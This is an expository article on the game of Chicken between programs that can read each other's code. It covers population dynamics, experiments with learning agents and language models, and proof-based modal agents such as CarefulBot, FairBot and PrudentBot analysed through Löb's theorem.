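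Someone who expects the other player to think alike could also draw the opposite conclusion. If both are going to submit the same program, two firm programs get 0 each and two responders get 2 each, which looks like a reason to submit the responder. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turned this thought into an equilibrium concept. Suppose that both players go straight with probability x. A player who considers changing to some other probability assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b, and otherwise will stay at x. The pair is in equilibrium if no change looks worthwhile on that assumption. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this gives

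x = (1−b) / (2(1+b)).

If b is 0, the players are independent and x is one half, as in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. If b is one half, x falls to one sixth, and they crash once in 36 games instead of once in four. If b is 1, both swerve.

Kundu and colleagues note that this argument for yielding depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed view of rational choice. It holds that a player should consider what a choice indicates about the other player as well as what it causes. Gibbard's rule excludes such evidence, so it blocks both this argument and the one for driving straight on.

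### A population of firm programs and responders

Gibbard also suggested that a mixed equilibrium may not require anyone to randomise. Each player could settle on a single action, so long as the other player doesn't know which type they are facing and has the right probabilities in mind. A large population of players who meet in random pairs fits this description. Suppose that some of them always submit the firm program and the rest always submit the responder. The payoffs to the player on the left are then:

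| | Firm | Responder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | 0 | 3 |
| Responder | 1 | 2 |

This is the payoff table of Chicken, with "firm" in place of going straight and "responder" in place of swerving. Because the programs can read each other's code, the players now compete over who submits the program that can't yield instead of over who goes straight, and they have the same reasons on each side as before.

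Let x be the share of players who submit the firm program. Firm programs then average 3(1−x) and responders average x + 2(1−x) = 2−x, so the firm program's advantage is 1−2x.

Now suppose that players gradually switch to whichever program is earning more. A common model of this process, the replicator dynamics, has each program's share grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Here that gives

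dx/dt = x(1−x)(1−2x).

The share of programs that always stand firm grows when it is below one half and shrinks when it is above, so it settles at one half.

| Share of firm programs | Firm program's average | Responder's average | Population's average | Meetings that crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3 (for a newcomer) | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
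| 75% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 56% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 (for a newcomer) | 0 | 100% |

A meeting ends in a crash with probability x², and the population averages 2(1−x²) per player. Both figures are the same as for two programs that each go straight with probability x. At the stable point, the average is 1.5 and a quarter of all meetings end in a crash. Players in ordinary Chicken also average 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium, so this population gains nothing from programs that can read code.

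Everyone would be better off in a population of only responders, where players average 2 and never crash. That population doesn't last, because the first player to switch to the firm program gets 3 in every meeting, and others copy them. A population of only firm programs doesn't last either, because everyone in it gets 0 and the first player to switch to a responder gets 1. Players then gain by switching to responders until only half the population is firm. In other versions of Chicken, the stable share of firm programs is p*, the probability of going straight in the mixed equilibrium.

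The result changes if the players come from two distinguishable groups, such as buyers and sellers, and every meeting pairs one of each. Suppose that 60% of buyers and 50% of sellers stand firm. Sellers then do better using responders, so fewer of them stand firm, which makes standing firm more attractive to buyers. The gap widens until every buyer stands firm and every seller yields. Nobody crashes, but the small initial difference leaves buyers with 3 and sellers with 1.

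Adding a third program to the single population can make matters worse. In a population of half firm programs and half responders, the exception program gets 1 from the first and 3 from the second. It averages 2, while everyone else averages 1.5, so it spreads. But firm programs win against it, and two exception programs crash. The three programs are in balance when 60% of players are firm, 20% submit responders and 20% submit exception programs:

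- the firm program averages 3 × 0.4 = 1.2;
- the responder averages 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2;
- the exception program averages 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2.

Under the replicator dynamics this balance is stable too. Crashes now end 40% of meetings, up from 25%, although the newcomer was designed to avoid crashing into firm programs. By yielding to them, it makes standing firm pay better, and more players do it. (Matching programs can also invade the half-and-half population, since they earn as much as the others there and get 2 from their own copies.)

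### Experiments with learning agents and language models

No published experiment appears to have had language models play Chicken by submitting programs that read each other's code. The nearest studies use other games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models wrote such programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model read an opponent's source code and write the best response to it, in coordination games and a foraging task.

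Difficulty reading code is probably not the obstacle for models. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model of 2025 answered correctly 88% of the time, even with the comments removed and the class names disguised.

Lin and colleagues' method would give different results in Chicken depending on whether the players revise their programs in turn or simultaneously. Suppose both start with the firm program. If they take turns writing a best response, the first to revise yields and the process stops. If they revise simultaneously, both yield. Each then sees that the other will swerve, so both go back to standing firm, and the cycle repeats.

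#### Learners that can predict each other

The closest direct test is *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, which used simple learning algorithms instead of language models. Each agent could base its action on a prediction of what the other would do against it. Each agent also had to act without predicting at least one time in a thousand, which kept the predictions from looping forever. Both agents adjusted their probabilities after each game. The payoffs were 30 each for swerving together, 40 for winning, 0 for yielding alone and −30 each for a crash.

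When two simple learners settled into different roles, as the buyers and sellers above did, one always went straight and the other always swerved. Small differences in their random starting points determined which learner took which role. Their payoffs averaged 20, but each would have received 30 if both had swerved.

LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", is one of the algorithms that account for their effect on the opponent's learning. Whoever submits a LOLA learner can choose how large a learning step it assumes the opponent takes. The next table gives the payoff to the learner on the left after 1,000 rounds of learning, averaged over 100 runs.

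| Assumed step | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A setting of 3 was best, or within the margin of error of the best, against every opponent. Two people choosing learners would therefore both choose 3 and get about 21 each, hardly more than the simple learners got. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a setting of 3 for both learners gave 29.8 of the 30 available from cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues also found that programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated more when they had more information about each other. In Chicken, each learner used its information about the other to try to reach the equilibrium it preferred.

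Some of the learners crashed when they used a simplified version of the formulas and assumed a large step for the opponent. When both agents are going straight, a simple learner starts to swerve more, because a crash is the worst outcome. But these learners calculated that the opponent was about to swerve, which made it worthwhile to keep going straight. Both made the same calculation, so neither swerved. Their learning rule included the mistake Gibbard described, which is to choose as if the other player had yet to respond.

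Learners that used the exact formulas avoided these crashes. For some intermediate settings, the most likely outcome for two LOLA learners was that both swerved. The crashes are therefore evidence about a particular approximation and don't show that learners that model each other generally crash.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent simulation. In one-off Chicken, a type of agent labelled AH used a "brute force strategy" and had a large advantage over learners, which had to adapt to it. When two AH agents played each other, they converged on the mutually catastrophic outcome. This happened under all three ways of setting the agents' reference point, the level from which an agent counts gains and losses.

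#### Language models without each other's code

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small language models on Snowdrift, a game with the same order of payoffs as Chicken (here 5, 3, 1 and 0). Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds, knowing the payoffs and what had happened so far but not each other's code or instructions. Each model was tested with 600 pairs, spread over six descriptions of the situation, such as a business deal or a dispute between countries.

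Two of the models, Qwen and Granite, mostly switched actions after every round. Both players alternated perfectly in 583 of the 600 Qwen pairs, and 88% of those pairs alternated in step, yielding together in one round and crashing in the next. Of the 599 Granite pairs, 526 alternated perfectly, 80% of them in step. A pair that alternates in step averages 1.5 per player per round, half of what it would get by always yielding together.

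The models' switching in Snowdrift may come more from habit than from reasoning about who should yield, although it resembles the simultaneous revision described above, in which each player responds to the other's last move. The same models also alternated in Harmony, a game in which one action is better whatever the other player does. Letting the players exchange a one-sentence message before each round made all four models steadier on average, and the rate of switching in Snowdrift fell by 52 percentage points.

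Kundu and colleagues tested their idea about similarity on larger models, using a version of Chicken where a crash lowers a player's score by 10 and winning or yielding alone changes it by only 1. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the models switched from defecting to cooperating as the percentage rose. In Chicken, the percentage mattered mainly when it was low. This may be because the crash penalty is so large that even independent players in the symmetric equilibrium go straight only one time in ten, which leaves little room for change.

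## The case for yielding to a program that cannot yield

Suppose player 1's program reads the other program and finds that it will go straight whatever happens. The argument for yielding is that swerving now gets player 1 a payoff of 1, while going straight gets 0. Player 1 may wish it had submitted a program that always goes straight, but that doesn't change either payoff.

A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* thought it seemed rational to yield to a program that always takes the aggressive action, because the situation it creates doesn't depend on how its opponent makes decisions. Similarly, a driver steers around a boulder rolling down the road without worrying about setting a bad precedent. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter observed that a rock resting on the gas pedal of the other car would beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. Another replied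 that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, and that its stupidity is irrelevant.

### When the other player became firm in order to win

A person who submits the firm program probably chose it in the hope that the other side would yield, which isn't true of a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* is a forum question about whether that should matter. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100. One player has deliberately become an agent that nukes anyone who doesn't cooperate and defects against anyone who does. It will even nuke a rock, because it wants its other victims to believe that surrender is their best option. Anyone who meets this agent is now playing Chicken against an opponent that always goes straight, and the question is whether they should do "the sensible thing" and give in.

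If the encounter is taken by itself, it makes sense to yield to an agent that cannot yield. The agent's motives explain how it came to be firm, but its opponent can still only yield or crash.

The objection is that a player known to yield gives others a reason to become firm. One reply to the question works out when this matters. Suppose that a share x of opponents would make the threat whatever anyone else did, and that the rest can predict how they'll be answered. If the player refuses to give in, the predictors don't bother with threats and cooperate, which pays 10, but the player gets −100 from the others. If the player always gives in, everyone makes the threat and the player gets 2 each time. Refusing is better when

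10(1−x) − 100x > 2,

which means that x is below about 7.3%. The reply considers that a very high share and doesn't expect so many "natural" extortionists.

In Chicken, let the predictors swerve against a player who refuses to yield, so that both swerve and get R. Refusing is then better when

x < (R−S) / (R−P),

or one half with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a crash paid −100 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to just under 1%, and yielding would be better in many more cases.

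Another commenter asked which opponents count as natural. Suppose someone expects to meet mostly players who give in, and accepts an occasional disaster as the cost. That person chose to be firm without considering this particular opponent, so refusing to yield wouldn't have deterred them. Counting such people raises x, perhaps by a lot. In the program game, moreover, a policy of refusing can deter only an opponent who expects it before submitting a program. (Whether a player should let the discovery of a commitment affect its choice at all is a separate dispute.)

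### Recognising a firm program by proof

A program that yields to firm opponents must first recognise them. The exception program recognises only one exact text. A more general method is to search for a proof of what the other program will do.

Barasz and colleagues studied programs of this kind in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using programs that reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Each program can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number, so a claim such as "this program goes straight against that one" becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. A modal agent is a program whose action depends only on which such claims are provable. The name comes from modal logic, which here treats "it is provable that" as an operator on sentences, written □.

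Modal agents respond to behaviour and ignore wording, so they treat two programs alike if PA proves that the two act alike against every opponent. The matching program is not a modal agent, because it rejects a copy of itself with one extra space. A modal agent that yields to the firm program also yields to a rewritten version if PA can prove that the two are equivalent. For the same reason, it can't treat a program that was "always mad" differently from an identical one that a clever player submitted to exploit it.

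These programs are idealised because they can search through proofs of any length. Barasz and colleagues note that versions with a limit on proof length exist, but that even these might take impractically long to run.

#### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem limits what can be proved about programs that search for proofs. It shows that PA can prove "if PA proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that PA can already prove. In symbols, if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

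Löb's theorem implies that PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Because 0 = 1 is false, proving "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that PA never proves 0 = 1, that is, that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, and so it would be inconsistent.

Logicians can add the missing statement as a new axiom. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each system can prove things that the earlier ones cannot.

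### A faulty theorem about Chicken

*Modal Chicken*, a forum post, tried to apply this approach to Chicken. Its writer wanted a program that would swerve against its own copies, and would swerve against other programs only if they went straight. An obvious rule, "swerve if and only if the other program goes straight", is contradictory when two copies meet, because they would have to act alike and also do the opposite of each other. A commenter, Alex Mennen, pointed out that no modal agent can follow this rule, because the rule depends on what the other program does and not on what is provable about it.

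The post instead used a program it called CarefulBot, which swerves if and only if there is a proof that the other program goes straight. It gave a theorem that when two copies of CarefulBot play each other, both swerve.

The theorem is wrong. Mennen found the flaw in its proof, which assumes that if the program swerves, it provably swerves. Many true statements aren't provable, so this doesn't follow. He also explained why no other proof could work. If both copies swerved, each would have found a proof that the other goes straight, and both proofs would have a false conclusion. So unless PA proves falsehoods, the two copies go straight and crash.

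Mennen thought that "CarefulBot" was a poor name for a program that goes straight unless it can prove that the other one will. He suggested reversing the rule, so that the program swerves unless it can prove that the other swerves. Another commenter proposed giving the name CarefulBot to this new program and calling the original something like BoldBot. With those names, the rules are:

- CarefulBot swerves unless it can prove that the other program swerves.
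- BoldBot goes straight unless it can prove that the other program goes straight.

CarefulBot generalizes the responder by going straight against any program that provably swerves against it, not just against "always swerve". BoldBot generalizes the exception program.

### Working out who swerves

Logicians can find out what modal agents do without writing proofs by using a Kripke frame, which is a set of "possible worlds". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on the method, compares the worlds to levels of imagination: reality, you imagining your opponent, you imagining your opponent imagining you.

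For these programs, it is enough to number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each world, a statement counts as provable if it is true in every lower-numbered world. No world comes before world 0, so every statement counts as provable there, even false ones. As the numbers rise, a statement can stop counting as provable, but it can't start again, because the world where it was false still has a lower number. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this fact to show that every modal agent eventually settles on one action. That is the action the program actually takes, and the early worlds are only steps in calculating it.

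When CarefulBot plays the firm program, "the firm program swerves" counts as provable in world 0, so CarefulBot goes straight. In world 1, the statement is no longer provable because the firm program went straight in world 0, so CarefulBot swerves, and it does the same in every later world.

The next table gives the action of the program on the left when both sides use PA.

| Program | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
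|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarefulBot | Firm | straight | swerve | swerve |
| BoldBot | Firm | swerve | swerve | swerve |
| CarefulBot | CarefulBot | straight | swerve | swerve |
| BoldBot | BoldBot | swerve | straight | straight |
| CarefulBot | BoldBot | straight | straight | straight |
| BoldBot | CarefulBot | swerve | swerve | swerve |

CarefulBot and BoldBot both yield to the firm program. Two CarefulBots both swerve and get 2 each. Two BoldBots crash, as commenters on *Modal Chicken* had already worked out. They didn't consider CarefulBot against BoldBot, but the calculation shows that CarefulBot goes straight and wins.

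#### Why CarefulBot beats BoldBot

The more cautious program wins, which may seem odd. Löb's theorem rules out the outcome in which neither program finds a proof, CarefulBot swerves and BoldBot goes straight, even though that outcome looks consistent with both rules.

Let A be the statement "CarefulBot goes straight" and B the statement "BoldBot swerves". PA can read the following off the two programs:

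- □B → A, because CarefulBot goes straight if it can prove that BoldBot swerves.
- □A → B, because BoldBot swerves if it can prove that CarefulBot goes straight.

If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, and the two rules make both true. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B. Each program finds its proof and acts on it, which makes A and B true. Barasz and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does.

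BoldBot yields to any program that provably goes straight, including CarefulBot. The corresponding programs that compare texts had the opposite result, and the exception program beat the responder.

#### A more ambitious rule

CarefulBot may seem to neglect its influence on the other program, since it checks whether that program swerves, not what would happen if CarefulBot went straight. *Modal Chicken* proposed a complicated program called AstuteBot, which was meant to reason: "If I don't swerve, my opponent will work that out and swerve, so I won't swerve." Mennen couldn't tell what AstuteBot was supposed to do, and noted that the post's explanation of it in words didn't match the formal conditions.

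A simpler attempt is a program that goes straight if there is a proof of "if this program goes straight, the other swerves", and otherwise swerves. This program is equivalent to CarefulBot. In the sequence of worlds, it and CarefulBot both go straight up to and including the first world where the opponent also goes straight, and swerve in every world after that. The "if" in the proof adds nothing because, as *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* warns about a similar rule, a logical implication need not reflect any real influence.

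The corrected CarefulBot does everything that AstuteBot was meant to do in the post. It swerves against itself and the firm program, goes straight against a program that always swerves, and wins against the original CarefulBot, now called BoldBot.

### Stronger and weaker proof systems

The results change if the two programs use different proof systems. A commenter on *Modal Chicken* argued that when two CarefulBots search for proofs in systems of different strength, the one with the stronger system wins. The commenter then noticed that swapping "swerve" and "go straight" turns CarefulBots into BoldBots, so the BoldBot with the weaker system should win. This made the commenter begin to doubt the original proof.

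Both results are correct. A program that searches in PA+1 can ignore world 0, because PA+1 rules out the inconsistency that world 0 represents. The calculation then gives:

| Program | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarefulBot with PA+1 | CarefulBot with PA | straight | straight | straight |
| CarefulBot with PA | CarefulBot with PA+1 | straight | swerve | swerve |
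| BoldBot with PA+1 | BoldBot with PA | swerve | swerve | swerve |
| BoldBot with PA | BoldBot with PA+1 | swerve | straight | straight |

The commenter's proof contained a slip. It treated "whatever the weaker system proves is true" as an axiom of the stronger system, which only has the axiom that the weaker system is consistent. But that axiom is enough for the proof. A CarefulBot swerves only when its search for a proof fails, so to prove that it will swerve, its opponent has to prove that the CarefulBot's system can't prove something. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would also prove that the CarefulBot's system is consistent.

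The weaker CarefulBot can't prove that the stronger one's proof system is consistent, so it finds no proof that its opponent will swerve, and it swerves. The stronger CarefulBot has the weaker system's consistency as an axiom. It can therefore prove that the weaker program's search will fail and that the program will swerve, so it goes straight.

When two BoldBots play, the stronger one again predicts the weaker one's move correctly. This time it predicts that the weaker one will go straight, so it follows its rule and swerves. When CarefulBot plays BoldBot, CarefulBot always wins, regardless of how strong their systems are.

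*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which the better predictor gets less. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10, and both are paid what they wrote if the total is at most 10. Otherwise neither gets anything. A human who knows that the other player is a perfect predictor writes 9, and the predictor, predicting this, writes 1. Among modal agents, the stronger of two BoldBots also gets less, while the stronger of two CarefulBots gets more. Predicting the opponent can therefore help or hurt a program in Chicken, depending on what the weaker program does when it can't prove anything.

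When the programs are equally strong, neither can prove that the other's search will fail. Two copies of CarefulBot therefore both take their default action and swerve, while two copies of BoldBot both take theirs and go straight.

A more elaborate prediction doesn't remove this dependence on an arbitrary choice. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* constructs a program for matching pennies that responds in each world to what its opponent did in the world before, and stops adjusting after a fixed number of worlds. In Chicken, such a program would do the opposite of its opponent's last action. With a high enough cutoff, it would avoid crashing into any program on a given finite list of modal agents. But two copies that start by going straight switch actions together in each world, so they crash if the cutoff is an even-numbered world and both swerve if it is odd-numbered.

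### What CarefulBot earns

The payoffs for programs that use PA are below. Each entry is the payoff to the player who submits the program on the left.

| | Firm | Always-swerve | CarefulBot | BoldBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always-swerve | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CarefulBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| BoldBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

CarefulBot does at least as well as BoldBot and always-swerve in every column, and it never crashes into any program in the table. Two players who both submit it get the fair outcome without having to agree on an exact text, which the matching program requires.

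However, two CarefulBots are not in equilibrium, because either owner could switch to the firm program and get 3 instead of 2. CarefulBot against the firm program is an equilibrium, but CarefulBot's owner gets only 1. The choice between CarefulBot and the firm program has the same payoffs as the choice between the responder and the firm program, so the same threshold of one half applies.

An opponent can also exploit CarefulBot without always going straight. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which chooses its move partly by checking how its opponent would treat a program that always defects. A similar program for Chicken could go straight if PA+1 proves that its opponent swerves against the firm program, and swerve otherwise. This testing program goes straight against CarefulBot and gets 3, because CarefulBot swerves against the firm program. It also beats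 BoldBot, but avoids crashing into the firm program or its own copies by swerving against them.

The test needs PA+1 because PA can't prove that CarefulBot's search will fail. CarefulBot's owner can respond by using a stronger system. If CarefulBot searches in PA+1, both programs swerve, and if it searches in PA+2, CarefulBot wins.

A stronger proof system doesn't help against the firm program, which doesn't try to prove anything. If player 1's program swerves against the firm program, player 2 can always get 3 by submitting the firm program. Therefore, in every equilibrium where player 1 submits such a program, player 2 gets 3 and player 1 gets 1.

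## The case for refusing to reward commitment

To avoid rewarding the firm program with a payoff of 3, some theorists recommend a program that removes the advantage of standing firm. Such a program has to go straight against the firm program at least some of the time. Its owner accepts a few crashes in the hope that other players will foresee them and submit a different program.

### The matching program in a mixed population

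The matching program refuses in this way, since it swerves only for an exact copy of itself.

Suppose that a few matching programs enter a population of firm programs and responders. Let f, s and m be the shares of firm programs, responders and matching programs. With the usual payoffs, their averages are:

- firm program: 3s;
- responder: f + 2s + m, which equals 1 + s;
- matching program: 3s + 2m.

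The matching program earns everything that the firm program earns, plus 2 whenever it meets a copy of itself, so the number of firm programs always falls relative to the number of matching programs. Once the firm programs are gone, matching programs average 2 + s and responders only 1 + s, so the responders disappear too. Under the replicator dynamics, any mixture that includes some matching programs ends up with only matching programs, which each get 2 and never crash.

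The next table shows the payoffs while responders make up half the population.

| Matching programs | Firm programs | Firm program's average | Responder's average | Matching program's average | Meetings that crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 (for a newcomer) | 25% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 24% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 16% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.5 (for a newcomer) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0% |

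The spread starts slowly, because a matching program with a 1% share earns only 0.02 more than its rivals.

Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on evolution of cooperation*, simulated a similar population. He added "Cooperators" to the hawks and doves of the biologists' game. A Cooperator acts as a dove towards its own group and as a hawk towards everyone else. When recognising a group member cost nothing, hawks and doves died out in all eight runs. (His payoffs made fighting better than yielding, so the game was closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to Chicken.)

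Recognition may reduce payoffs, however, and a small group that relies on it can then fail to spread. In two of Sobkowicz's eight runs with such a penalty, the hawks took over completely. In Chicken, if reading the other program's code reduces the matching program's payoff by c in every meeting, the matching program earns more than the firm program only when its share m is greater than c/2. If c is 0.1, that share must be more than 5%.

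### When two matching programs differ

Sobkowicz began each run with six groups of Cooperators, and players could move to a more successful group. Without recognition costs, half the runs ended with a single group and half with two or more groups that still fought each other. More than one group could remain because the simulation ignored small differences in payoff.

Without that allowance, the largest group should win. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reached this conclusion about strategies that recognise their own kind by a tag, and it also holds for matching programs in Chicken. If 60% of players submit one version and 40% submit another, the first averages 1.2 and the second 0.8, so the first version's share keeps growing. Until it has taken over, though, many meetings end in a crash (48% at the start).

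Two players who meet once can't wait for a population to settle on one version. Interviewed about this difficulty in *49*, an episode of an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld imagined one person writing "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". These programs defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compared a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

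In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this conflict does little harm. Two mismatched programs both defect and get 1 each, as the players would have in the ordinary game, so trying to cooperate leaves them no worse off. In Chicken, the mismatched programs crash and get 0, when either player could have got 1 by yielding.

Let k be the chance that the other player, who is sure to submit some version of the matching program, has written exactly the same text. The matching program then averages 2k, while a responder gets 1. Matching is the better choice only when k is greater than

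(S−P) / (R−P),

which is one half with the usual payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four numbers, the matching program averages 1 + k against such an opponent and a program that always defects gets 1, so any chance of a match is enough.

A looser test of the other program's text would identify more of the friendly programs, but it also has problems. Barasz and colleagues considered giving the program a list of acceptable texts. In Chicken, if player 1's program lists player 2's but player 2's doesn't list player 1's, player 1 swerves and player 2 wins. A program could instead look for a telling phrase. Oesterheld recalled that many programs in an early Prisoner's Dilemma tournament checked their opponents for particular words, and that the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

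### FairBot in Chicken

A program that proves things about its opponent's behaviour doesn't need to recognise its text. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot works like DupocBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only on proof that its opponent will, but it has no limit on the length of its proofs. The rule for Chicken is:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that the other program swerves against this one, swerve.
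2. Otherwise, go straight.

A comment on *Modal Chicken* likened FairBot to the program now called BoldBot, but BoldBot swerves if it can prove that the other program goes straight, not if it can prove that the other program swerves.

FairBot's rule depends on actions, not payoffs, so logicians' proofs about its behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma also hold in Chicken. Two FairBots both swerve, by Löb's theorem. They do so even if they are written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues found that they do so even if they search for proofs in systems that contradict each other. Oesterheld showed that FairBot also cooperates with several programs of quite different design. In Chicken, the matching program crashes into all of them.

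If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never swerves while its opponent goes straight, so it can get 3, 2 or 0, but never the 1 that comes from yielding. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium, since a player who switched to a program that goes straight, such as the firm program, would crash and get 0.

#### Why the burden of proof matters

Two programs that give each other the benefit of the doubt, each swerving unless it can prove that the other goes straight, crash in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma such a program is called CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Each CupodBot goes straight if it can prove that the other will, and by Löb's theorem both can prove this. By the same theorem, two FairBots can each prove that the other will swerve, so both swerve.

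Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by showing that CupodBot also loses to FairBot. Swapping the two actions throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs therefore take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never swerves against a program that goes straight, so it must be the one that goes straight and gets 3, while CupodBot swerves and gets 1.

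#### Refusing to share with those who yield

FairBot swerves even against programs that reward commitment. When it plays a program that always swerves, each gets 2. The same happens with the responder, although any program that always stands firm gets 3 against it.

Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot is stricter. In Chicken, it swerves only if it finds a proof in PA that the other program swerves against it and a proof in the stronger system PA+1 that the other program goes straight against the firm program. In effect, it shares only with programs that also refuse to yield to the firm program. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left. All the proof-based opponents search for proofs in PA, except in PrudentBot's second test, which uses PA+1.

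| | Firm | Always-swerve | Responder | CarefulBot | BoldBot | Matching | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Because of this difference, PrudentBot can spread but FairBot cannot. In a population of half firm programs and half responders, a FairBot averages 1 while the other programs average 1.5, so it dies out. PrudentBot gets 0 against firm programs, 3 against responders and 2 against its copies. The matching program gets the same payoffs, so PrudentBot takes over the population in the same way, and different people can write it in different ways.

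PrudentBot also resists invasion better than FairBot. In a population of FairBots, programs that always swerve earn 2 like everyone else, so nothing stops their share from drifting upwards. If that share passes two thirds, a program that always stands firm earns more than 2 and can invade. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, most populations ended as a similar mixture of DupocBot and programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot prevents the drift by earning 3 against programs that always swerve and leaving them 1.

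Both programs still crash every time they meet a firm opponent that is already there, and they also crash into BoldBot and the matching program.

### Refusing with a set probability

A program can make standing firm unprofitable by crashing into a firm opponent just often enough to cancel what the opponent gains by winning, so it doesn't need to crash every time.

Let F be the payoff that the refusing player considers fair for the other player, and let r be the probability of going straight against a firm program. The firm program's owner then expects (1−r)T + rP. This is no more than F when r is at least

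(T−F) / (T−P).

If the fair outcome is for both to swerve, F is 2 and this comes to one third. At exactly one third, the firm program's owner expects 2 from either standing firm or accepting the fair outcome, so the refuser goes straight slightly more often than that to make standing firm the worse choice.

The refuser's expected payoff is (1−r)S + rP, or about two thirds. Yielding would have given it 1, and going straight every time would have given it 0. The refuser gives up about a third of a point in each meeting with a firm program to take away the full point the other player would otherwise gain by standing firm.

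The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this kind of rule for the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is $10 and the second player considers an equal split fair. Rejecting every worse offer gives the proposer a good reason to be fair, but it leaves the second player with nothing if the proposer offers $4 anyway. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept the $4 with a probability slightly below five sixths. The proposer, who would keep $6, then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an equal split. Under the same rule, the second player accepts even a $1 offer more than half the time.

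A later forum post applied the rule to a version of Chicken in which winning pays 5, yielding alone costs 1 and a crash costs each player 100. It took a payoff of 2 as fair, since the players could toss a coin to decide who wins. The refuser then needs to go straight only about 3% of the time. (A more destructive crash calls for fewer refusals.)

The rule doesn't depend on when or why the other program became firm. Yudkowsky argued that the other player therefore can't get around it by committing earlier.

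#### Writing the rule as a program

Changing FairBot's second instruction gives a program that follows the rule. It swerves if it can prove that the other program will, and otherwise it goes straight with probability r. Two copies still both swerve. If r is just above one third and the program can't prove that its opponent will swerve, the opponent gets less than 2, whether it swerves, goes straight or randomizes between the two.

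*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* has a general construction that gives a harsher version. Its programs settle on an outcome that suits everyone if they can prove that the others will play their part. Otherwise they play an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In Chicken, the programs could both swerve when the proofs succeed and use the mixed equilibrium when they fail, going straight half the time. Any opponent that fails the test gets an expected payoff of exactly 1.5, whatever it does. The refuser's expected payoff against a firm program falls from two thirds to one half.

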